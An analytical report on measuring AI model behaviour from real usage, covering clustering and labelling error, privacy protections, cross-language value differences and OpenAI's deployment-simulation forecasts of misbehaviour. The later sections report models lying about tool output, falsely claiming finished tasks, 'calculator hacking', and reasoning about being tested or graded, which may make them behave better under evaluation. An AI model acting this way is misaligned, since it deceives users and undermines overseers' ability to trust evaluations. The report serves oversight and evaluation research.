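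Publishing only aggregates also limits how an auditor can combine labels. Huang and colleagues could normally relate only two attributes at a time, such as Claude's values and the user's. To study how often Claude echoed the values of users it supported or resisted, they needed to include a third attribute, Claude's response. So they drew a new sample of 1.5 million conversations, divided it by Claude's response, and labelled the values separately in each part. An outside auditor with only the published tables could not do this, or check whether Claude still echoes users' values when the task is held constant.

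### What clustering does to a conversation

Before anyone sees Claude's summaries of the conversations, software turns each summary into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that works like coordinates, so summaries with similar meanings lie close together.

The k-means algorithm then divides these points into $k$ groups, a number that the analyst chooses. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres, or leaves it unchanged:

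$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - c_{g(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$, and $c_{g(i)}$ is the centre of its group.

The algorithm produces $k$ groups whether or not the data have natural divisions. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum without clear gaps, so many boundaries are partly arbitrary. One topic can end up in several clusters because Claude summarised similar conversations in different words. A small topic can share a cluster with unrelated ones, and the tool merges clusters that are below the minimum sizes.

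Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. One run might put 1,000 conversations about family conflict in a single cluster, while another splits them into clusters of 600 and 400. An auditor who compared only the largest cluster in each run would see a 40 percent fall, even though the conversations were the same. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with questions that have fixed answers, and suggests using open-ended clusters to explore what each category contains.

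Tamkin and colleagues tested how well the tool recovers a known mix of topics. They had Claude write 19,476 ordinary conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad topics, and the tool assigned 94 percent to the right topic. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful or unethical subjects, it assigned 84 percent correctly. The drop partly reflects the test, because some of the harmful topics overlapped and Claude's evasiveness made some of the conversations worse. The lower accuracy is still a concern for an audit of how a model responds to harmful requests.

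In that test, the tool had the list of broad topics. When it created its own categories, it put many questions about geopolitics in a cluster named "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The name is accurate, but an auditor would not expect to find political disputes there.

Each conversation can belong to only one cluster per question, but Anthropic estimates that roughly 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. If each of these covers two topics and the rest cover one, the clusters miss about 9 percent of all topic occurrences. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, they found that summaries of long conversations sometimes omitted a topic, but typically kept the more harmful request if there was one. This could make harmful topics appear more common, relative to others, than they are.

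This affects the task labels in *Values in the Wild* more than its value counts, because the labelling model could list several values for a conversation but assigned it only one task. If the model labelled the Japanese man's conversation as a medical question, the honesty Claude recommended towards his mother would appear as a value Claude expresses when giving medical information.

Clustering also affects the study's five broad families. Huang and colleagues grouped the 3,307 values into 266 clusters, then 26, then five, and edited the names by hand. Practical values led epistemic ones by about 9 percentage points. The 26 mid-level clusters each hold almost 4 percent of mentions on average, so moving one of average size from the practical family to the epistemic one would shrink the gap to less than 2 points. The finding that both families are large is fairly safe, but the exact gap depends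 on how the researchers and the algorithm drew the boundaries.

### Values in four English words or fewer

The labelling model in *Values in the Wild* summarised each value in one to four English words, whatever the language of the conversation. Short labels make it possible to count values across hundreds of thousands of conversations, but they leave out much of what a reply conveys. "Honesty" could mean that Claude was frank with a man about his illness, or that it advised him to be frank with his mother. Some labels keep more context, such as those distinguishing personal, team, patient and learner autonomy.

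Huang and colleagues acknowledge that English keywords may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives. A Japanese speaker's sense of obligation to a parent might be labeled "filial piety", "family duty" or "respect for elders". If Claude expresses that idea in 60 conversations and each label appears in 20, a minimum of 25 conversations per label would exclude all three, even though the idea appears often enough to report.

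The fixed list of values in Anthropic's July 2026 study avoids this problem. But because that list came from *Values in the Wild*, a value too rare to appear in its 2025 results could not enter the list directly. The labels can also distort comparisons between languages. If the labelling model tends to tag polite forms of address in Hindi as "warmth", part of Claude's apparent warmth in Hindi comes from the labels. The study then reduces the labels further, to four axes.

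### How much privacy do these losses buy?

The subjectivity filter adds no privacy protection, since the same privacy rules could apply to factual conversations. Limiting each conversation to one cluster is mainly a convenience. Auditors could therefore correct some of the errors these steps introduce without compromising users' privacy. They could label a random sample of the conversations that a filter removes, repeat the clustering several times, and report how many conversations fell into groups below the minimum size.

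Minimum group sizes, limiting researchers to aggregates, and reviewing clusters before release all help protect people's privacy. Tamkin and colleagues measured the combined effect of the tool's safeguards on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, using an AI model to look for information that could identify a person or small group. The model found such information in about 10 percent of the original conversations, in about 1.5 percent after Claude had summarised them to leave out private details, and in none of the final cluster descriptions.

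Most of the reduction thus came from the summaries, before the minimum group sizes applied. Finding no problems in the final descriptions is weaker evidence than finding none in 5,000 conversations would be. At about 100 conversations per cluster, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when estimating costs, there would be only about 50 descriptions to check. Finding no problems in 50 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 percent.

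In a more adversarial test of the pilot's data, Anthropic gave the clusters it planned to publish to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to identify users or learn something private about them. The test assumed an intruder with access to public information, full knowledge of the method and the most capable AI models. The specialists did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated phrases specific to that software. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, because many unrelated people use the project and nothing connected the cluster to any of them.

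This is good evidence that the published data are hard to exploit, although one team had only two weeks. It is weaker evidence about the tool alone, because Anthropic's staff had already checked every cluster by hand. Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive, and the same checks may be hard to maintain in a larger programme.

In response to the Imperial test, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. If it applied a similar rule to value labels, audits could lose many of the less common values. Three quarters of the values in *Values in the Wild* each appeared in fewer than about 123 conversations, so a minimum of 125 users per value would have hidden all of them.

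A larger sample could recover some of these values. With four times as many conversations, a value that appears in about 0.01 percent of them could meet a minimum of 125 people, as long as few users contributed more than one conversation. At the price Tamkin and colleagues reported, processing them would cost about $600. Each published group would still contain at least 125 people, although an intruder could be more confident that a particular user was in the sample.

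## If two samples differ, has the model changed or have its users?

Two samples can show different values even after the same filtering and labelling. One model may be more cautious, or its users may ask more often about medicines and lawsuits. Anthropic's July 2026 study compared three Claude models in twenty languages and used statistical controls to separate these explanations.

### Three models in twenty languages

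Anthropic wanted to know whether its models express different values and whether Claude treats speakers of different languages differently. It used 309,815 subjective conversations, split equally among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with about 5,000 for each pairing of model and language. Claude labelled which of the 339 values appeared in the replies, as well as the user's values, the task and the topic. The researchers then reduced the value labels to four axes.

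| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages that lean furthest each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, adaptability | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth–rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
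| Candour–execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation | Dutch; Indonesian |

Some axes have ends that can appear in the same conversation. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, depth could appear with brevity, and candour with execution, though warmer replies tended to be less rigorous. The axes also share some values. Accommodation, for example, contributes strongly to both deference and brevity, so a labelling model that tags it too often would shift a model's position on two axes.

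Languages differed most in warmth–rigour and candour–execution. Anthropic points out that two people who ask Claude what it thinks of the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may form different impressions of the plan.

The models' average positions, in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations, were as follows.

| Model | Deference–caution | Warmth–rigour | Depth–brevity | Typical behaviour |
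|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 deference | 0.17 warmth | 0.14 brevity | Affirms ideas, jokes, comforts |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 deference | 0.10 rigour | 0.08 brevity | Gets to the point, does what was asked |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 caution | About 0.07 rigour (inferred) | 0.23 depth | Flags risks, criticises candidly |

Anthropic's profile of Opus 4.7 has no figure for warmth–rigour. Since the three models have equal samples, their averages should sum to zero, which puts Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 toward rigour. That is slightly less than Opus 4.6's score, although Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the most rigorous of the three.

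Anthropic calls these differences small relative to the variation between conversations. The largest, between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on deference–caution, is 0.38 standard deviations. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation has about a 61 percent chance of being more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one, so a single conversation is weak evidence of which model wrote it. But chance can't explain the gap, because with about 103,000 conversations per model, the margin of error for each average is below 0.01 standard deviations.

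### What the 15 percent means

According to The Decoder, the four axes capture 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values that remains after controlling for task, topic and user values. This doesn't mean that the choice of model explains 15 percent of Claude's behaviour.

The axes replace each conversation's 339 labels with four numbers. If the labels all varied equally and independently, any four axes would capture 4/339, or 1.2 percent, of the variation. Anthropic's axes capture 15 percent, so they summarise a real pattern in the labels. Because they leave out the other 85 percent, two models could match on all four axes while differing in, say, how often they express respect for tradition.

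The choice of model accounts for about 3 percent of the variation across conversations on the deference–caution axis. The average squared distance of the three models' averages from zero is about 0.03, and the variance across conversations is 1.

### Equal samples and real traffic

Sampling the same number of conversations from each language makes languages easier to compare. In a sample proportional to traffic, a language with half a percent of conversations would supply about 500 for each model. The margin of error for its average would be about 0.09 standard deviations, as large as some of the differences between models. With 5,000 conversations, the margin is about 0.03. Equal samples also give every model the same mix of languages, so language mix cannot explain a gap between models.

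However, the overall average of an equal sample does not describe what people typically encounter. For that, an analyst has to weight each group's average by its share of real traffic:

$$\hat\mu = \sum_g W_g\,\bar y_g$$

Here $\bar y_g$ is the average in group $g$ and $W_g$ is that group's share of traffic. Anthropic's sample would need 60 weights, one for each pairing of model and language.

Suppose that Claude averages 0.2 standard deviations toward rigour in English, 0.2 toward warmth in Hindi, and zero in the other 18 languages. A sample with equal numbers from each language averages zero. If English makes up 50 percent of real traffic and Hindi 3 percent, the average real conversation is about 0.09 standard deviations toward rigour. Weighting the sample to match real traffic makes the estimate less precise, because half of the estimate then depends on the one-twentieth of the sample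 that is in English. If the other 18 languages share the remaining traffic equally, the 309,815 conversations give about the same precision as a random sample of 59,000, which is still ample.

These weights describe the average conversation. To describe the average user, an analyst would also have to divide each conversation's weight by the number of conversations its user had. Even then, a Hindi speaker would learn more from the average for Hindi conversations than from the overall average.

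### What post-stratification can repair

Post-stratification means sorting a sample into groups after it is drawn, then weighting each group to its known share of the population. It can also correct some of the error caused by missing data. In the earlier example of users who withhold sensitive chats, Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" in 20 percent of conversations about health or relationships and 2 percent of the rest. The withheld chats lowered the estimated prevalence from 3.8 to 3.0 percent. An analyst who knew that sensitive conversations made up 10 percent of all traffic could recover the correct figure by calculating 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 percent.

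Weighting works only if the missing conversations in each group resemble the remaining ones. If Claude had expressed healthy boundaries in 30 percent of the withheld sensitive conversations, the true prevalence would be 4.3 percent, but the weighted estimate would still be 3.8 percent and the analyst would see no sign of the error. The Census Bureau's vaccine survey had a similar problem in 2021, when its estimate was more than 10 percentage points too high even after weighting for education and race.

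Post-stratification also cannot make up for a group that is missing from the sample. Anthropic may know exactly how much of Claude.ai's traffic is in Amharic, but its sample contains no Amharic conversations to weight. An analyst could substitute conversations in a similar language by assuming that Claude behaves the same way in both. Substituting consumer chats for business traffic would require a much stronger assumption.

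### Splitting a gap into mix and behaviour

Weighting samples to real traffic does not show whether a difference between two models comes from the models or from their users. Suppose 70 percent of model A's conversations are about editing and 30 percent are about health, while model B's are 40 percent editing and 60 percent health. Both models express harm reduction in 10 percent of editing conversations and 40 percent of health conversations. The overall rate is 19 percent for A and 28 percent for B, only because people use B more for health advice.

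Demographers have long had the same problem with death rates, since a country can have more deaths per person than another simply because its people are older. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a method that splits such a difference into a part due to the population's age structure and a part due to the death rates at each age, as Paglino explains in *Estimating group-specific contributions to differences between demographic measures*. For two models, with $u$ for a task's share of use and $r$ for the rate at which a value appears in it, the split is

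$$P_B-P_A=\underbrace{\sum_c (u_{B,c}-u_{A,c})\,\frac{r_{A,c}+r_{B,c}}{2}}_{\text{mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_c \frac{u_{A,c}+u_{B,c}}{2}\,(r_{B,c}-r_{A,c})}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

The first sum changes the mix of tasks while holding the rates at their average for the two models. The second changes the rates while holding the mix at its average. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the other terms cancel and leave the full gap.

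The table keeps model A and both mixes of tasks as they are, and varies only model B's behaviour.

| Model B's behaviour | Rate in editing | Rate in health advice | Overall rate | Gap from A (points) | Due to mix | Due to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 10% | 40% | 28% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| More cautious about health | 10% | 45% | 31% | 12 | 9.75 | 2.25 |
| Less cautious in both tasks | 8% | 35% | 24.2% | 5.2 | 8.55 | −3.35 |

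In the last row, B is less cautious than A in both tasks but looks more cautious overall because its users ask for so much health advice.

Kitagawa's formula uses averages by convention. In the second row, the behaviour part would be 1.5 points with A's mix of tasks and 3 points with B's, and the formula gives the midpoint. An auditor who cares about A's users in particular should use A's mix.

Das Gupta extended the method in 1978 to handle several factors at once, so an auditor could separate the contributions of task, language and plan. But these contributions do not measure how strongly each factor influences a model's values. The U.S. Census Bureau's manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of race and poverty in the United States. Race might strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet contribute almost nothing to a change in the poverty rate between two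 years if the racial composition barely changed. Similarly, task type may strongly affect how cautious Claude is, but it cannot explain a gap between two models whose users bring the same mix of tasks.

### When controls remove too little

Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values, in effect comparing the models in similar conversations. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, the localisation specialist hilaryan (2026) concluded that the differences between languages "cannot be explained away by people in different languages simply asking different things". This conclusion is too strong, because the controls account only for differences that the labels record.

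Two requests with the same label, such as "career advice", can differ in ways the label doesn't capture. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) includes a qualitative comparison of 30 pairs of real prompts. Prompts became more specific over time, high-volume use was associated with more templated prompts, and prompts from different regions differed culturally and linguistically. Thirty pairs are too few to show how common such differences are.

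People also choose their model. In its February 2026 data, Anthropic found that paying users, who have access to every model, used Opus for 55 percent of computing tasks but only 45 percent of educational ones. Controlling for task accounts for that difference, but not for differences between people who bring the same task. Among people who want feedback on an essay, for example, those who want blunt criticism may choose Opus while those who want encouragement keep Sonnet, the default. People who pay may also differ from people who don't, and Anthropic doesn't list the user's plan among its controls.

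Users may also choose requests to suit the model. Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks about 3.5 hours long in API data and 19 hours long in Claude.ai data, compared with 2 hours on METR's fixed set of tasks. Anthropic suggests that the estimates from usage are higher partly because people bring tasks they are confident will work, and partly because they can break a task into steps and correct Claude along the way. If people trust Opus with harder problems, its conversations may call for more caution even when they have the same labels as Sonnet's.

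Errors in the labels also leave part of the difference in mix uncorrected. In the example where A and B behave identically, suppose the labelling model confuses editing with health advice in a tenth of conversations. B's "editing" group then contains more mislabelled health conversations than A's, so B looks more cautious within that group. An auditor who used these labels to control for the mix would attribute about 3.5 of the 9 points to behaviour, although the true figure is zero.

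However, users' choice of Opus over Sonnet probably does not explain Anthropic's main result. If cautious people preferred Opus, both versions should lean toward caution, but on that axis Opus 4.6 is only 0.05 standard deviations from Sonnet 4.6 and 0.33 from Opus 4.7. The choice between the two Opus versions could still matter, because some people may have stayed with 4.6 because they disliked 4.7's warnings.

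### When controls remove too much

Controlling for what users say can hide a real difference between models if users are responding to the model. Suppose people ask two models whether to accept a job in another city, and model B asks how their family feels about it. Users mention family as something they value in 20 percent of conversations with model A and 40 percent with B. Both models express "family bonds" in 60 percent of the conversations where the user mentions family and 10 percent of the others. The overall rate is 20 percent for A and 30 percent for B, but controlling for whether users mention family removes this difference.

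B's question causes the whole gap. But an auditor who controls for the user's values will compare the models separately in conversations with and without a mention of family, find no difference in either group, and wrongly conclude that the models behave alike.

Some evidence suggests that users respond to a model's wording. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of messages from ShareChat and WildChat, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Users were generally more likely to question or dispute an answer when it contained cues such as expressions of uncertainty or appeals to outside authority. This association may not be causal, since a difficult question could lead to both an uncertain answer and a sceptical user. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that the values a user states late in a conversation are independent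 of the model.

One remedy is to control only for what the user said before the model replied. Biswas and Lin took the topic and purpose of each conversation from the user's first message, which none of the model's replies could have influenced. They acknowledge that this misses later changes of topic. In a values audit, it would also miss anything a user planned to mention from the start but brought up only later. An auditor could run the analysis once with controls from the first message and once with controls from the whole conversation, then report whether the gap between models changes.

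Adding controls can move an estimate in either direction, so a longer list of controls does not necessarily bring it closer to the truth. In the February 2026 data, the gap in success rate between long-standing and newer users fell from about 5 percentage points to 3 when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, then rose to about 4 with the full set of controls.

### Replay and random assignment

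Replay, which OpenAI's researchers used to forecast misbehaviour, avoids matching conversations by their labels. In a comparison of values, both models would write the next reply to the same real conversations, so differences in what users ask could not affect the result. Researchers who replay requests from both models' users can also do the Kitagawa calculation without sorting the requests into tasks.

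But replay ignores how people would have adapted to the other model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this adaptation in a December 2023 experiment on image generators. They randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which, and gave them at least ten attempts to recreate a target picture. The DALL-E 3 group wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer, and their images were closer to the target by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations.

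The researchers then replayed each group's prompts through the other model.

| Prompts written for | Generated by DALL-E 2 | Generated by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Giving the old prompts to the new model produced 51 percent of the gain, and Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to people adapting their prompts. But that split depends on using the old prompts. With the new prompts, the change of model accounts for 0.0144, or 88 percent of the gain, because the longer prompts did little for DALL-E 2. Averaging the two figures, as in Kitagawa's formula, attributes about 70 percent of the gain to the model. These numbers may not apply to chatbots, but they show that replaying only one model's prompts can give an incomplete answer.

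A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts, and this rewriting removed 58 percent of the gain. A faithful replay must therefore include the original system prompt and any hidden rewriting, as well as the words that users typed.

Random assignment gives the total effect of changing the model. If Anthropic randomly gave some users Opus 4.7 and others Sonnet 4.6, the two groups would start with the same plans, habits and needs on average. Any systematic difference in their later requests would result from the model they received, so the comparison would need no controls for task or user values. With about 8,500 users per group and one conversation per user, the margin of error would be about 0.03 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the gap between the two models on deference–caution.

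Paying customers might object to losing their choice of model, so a company could randomise only the default for new accounts and let people switch. It would then have to group users by the model they were assigned, even if they switched, because people who keep a model probably like its style. This would understate the difference between the models but avoid reintroducing self-selection.

Researchers can't randomly assign people a native language, but they can translate conversations. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested its labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages and did not rule out some remaining bias. This tested the labelling rather than Claude, because Claude's replies already existed. To test Claude itself, researchers could translate only the users' requests and have Claude answer them in each language. If Claude were still warmer in Hindi than in Russian,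 differences in what people ask could not be the reason, although a translated Russian request may not be phrased as a Hindi speaker would phrase it.

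## How close do these estimates come when they can be checked?

Auditors rarely learn how far off their estimates were, because nobody has the true figure. The vaccine surveys of 2021 were an exception, since the government had counted the doses. An AI developer can run a similar check whenever it releases a model, by using old logs to forecast how often the new model will misbehave and then counting the misbehaviour in real traffic after the release. OpenAI's researchers did this for several models in the GPT-5 series and published the results in June 2026, calling the method deployment simulation.

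### How deployment simulation works

To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message, and GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply in software that imitated ChatGPT. An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers were not yet tracking. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply using a fixed prompt for each kind they did track, and the share of replies it flagged became the forecast. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers ran the same graders on its real traffic.

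They tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For these, the grader also reads the model's reasoning, the private text it writes before answering.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, all from the filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic described earlier. About 700,000 of them came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use in March 2026. The researchers simulated only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

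The rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000 replies, so Williams and colleagues mostly measure error as a ratio. If $\hat r$ is the forecast and $r$ the rate measured after release,

$$\text{multiplicative error} = \max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\ \frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

The error is the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 2 whether the measured rate is 5 or 20. The researchers add half a case to each count so that a count of zero doesn't make the ratio infinite.

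### Predicting the direction of change

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change could also get a high correlation, because some categories are always far more common than others.

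A harder test is whether the forecast shows which behaviours will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used before releases. They did this for nine categories of disallowed content at the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, or 27 cases in total.

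| Change measured after release | Simulation predicted the direction | Challenging Prompts predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right about all four large changes, and Challenging Prompts was right about two. The forecasts for the two earlier launches were retrospective. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where every model had a perfect score. The test couldn't show a change there, which is a weakness, but those three misses were not predictions in the wrong direction.

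The first row of the table includes only behaviours that turned out to change a lot, but before a release a developer has only the forecasts. By Williams and colleagues' published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases. It had the right direction in 10 of them, and in 7 the measured change was also that large. A forecast of a large change is therefore a good reason to investigate, although it will sometimes be a false alarm.

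### GPT-5.4 and the assumption of no change

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts they scored were therefore blind to the results but not complete before the release.

The main baseline was the assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The table shows the number of flagged replies per 100,000 for eight of the 20 categories.

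| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
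| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate what its tools had done three times as often as GPT-5.2. An audit of simulated replies would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. However, the simulation underestimated the frequency of this behaviour in another model by a factor of 21.

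For the registered test, the researchers used a score that penalises a forecast for making the observed count improbable. If the graders flag $K$ of $N$ replies and the forecast rate is $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave no support to the hypothesis that the simulation was more accurate (p = 0.66).

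This average depends heavily on the common categories. The same twofold error adds 30 times as much to it for a behaviour at 300 per 100,000 as for one at 10. Leaving out only fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead. But ratios, which treat rare and common behaviours alike, don't clearly favour the simulation either. Based on the published rates, the median error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 1.5 for both the simulation and "no change".

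After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues also found a typing mistake in their registration. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" prediction look much worse than it was. A second correction strengthened the rate estimates based on Challenging Prompts. The simulation still beat those estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but they don't treat that result as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the data.

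The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. The researchers attribute this difference partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when there is little real change to detect.

### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from ChatGPT, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from their conversations with the old one. To separate these two errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write replies to two sets of conversations, one from GPT-5.2's users, as in the forecast, and one from GPT-5.4's users after the release.

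Let $r(5.4\to5.2)$ and $r(5.4\to5.4)$ be the rates of a behaviour in these two simulations, and $r(5.4)$ the rate in real GPT-5.4 traffic. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{change in conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

In the first factor, only the conversations differ. The second factor compares the same model in the same kind of conversations, so any gap beyond chance must come from the simulated environment.

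Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real traffic, 20 times when the model replays its own users' conversations, and 10 times when it replays older conversations. Replaying halves the rate and using older conversations halves it again, so the forecast is a quarter of the real rate. If the older conversations had instead produced 40 cases, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have matched the real rate.

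For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask. The result also weakens the objection that replay ignores how users adapt to a new model. GPT-5.4's own conversations include whatever adaptation had happened when they were collected, and using them instead changed no rate by more than about 2.5-fold. But they came from the second and third weeks after release, too early to capture slow changes in habits. Williams and colleagues also caution against assuming that the method would still work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

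The environment has improved, at least by OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median environment error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, however, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

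### Do models suspect a test?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make a forecast too low. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test, searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and looked there for any discussion of oversight or grading, which they call metagaming.

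| Sign of suspicion | Real traffic | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The ordinary tests included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to elicit scheming. The separate copy usually identified them by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

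The match in the first row is unsurprising, since the simulated conversations are real ones up to the final reply. The other two rows are stronger evidence because they concern what GPT-5.2 wrote while answering, though they don't capture any suspicion the model didn't write down.

Work with software tools is harder to simulate. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to forecast, so they had another model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to pick the real one, so it would pick an indistinguishable simulation 50 percent of the time. It picked the simulated session only 11.6 percent of the time at first, but 49.5 percent once the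 simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

Newer models seem to show more awareness of being tested in such simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions. The comparison is imperfect because several models produced the original sessions. OpenAI also notes that metagaming was about equally common in real and simulated sessions.

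The models' suspicion that they are being tested matters less for comparing the two. Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested. But the absolute rates are less trustworthy, since both models might behave worse when they are sure the work is real.

### Forecasts from public conversations

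Outside auditors can replay the public WildChat conversations but not OpenAI's private logs. To test how closely WildChat replays match behavior in ChatGPT traffic, Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the rates with those in each model's ChatGPT traffic.

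For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent ChatGPT conversations. That is surprisingly good for chats from 2023 and 2024. But across all five models, 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 is compatible with a measured rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

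WildChat was somewhat useful for comparing models. Forecasts based on it correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of cases, where guessing would be right half the time. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the WildChat ranking and the real one had an average correlation of 0.57. This within-category figure is more relevant to an audit than the overall correlation between forecast and measured rates (0.65), which is again raised by some categories always being common.

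The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agent work, including lying about tools and claiming to have completed a task. WildChat has few conversations of this kind. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

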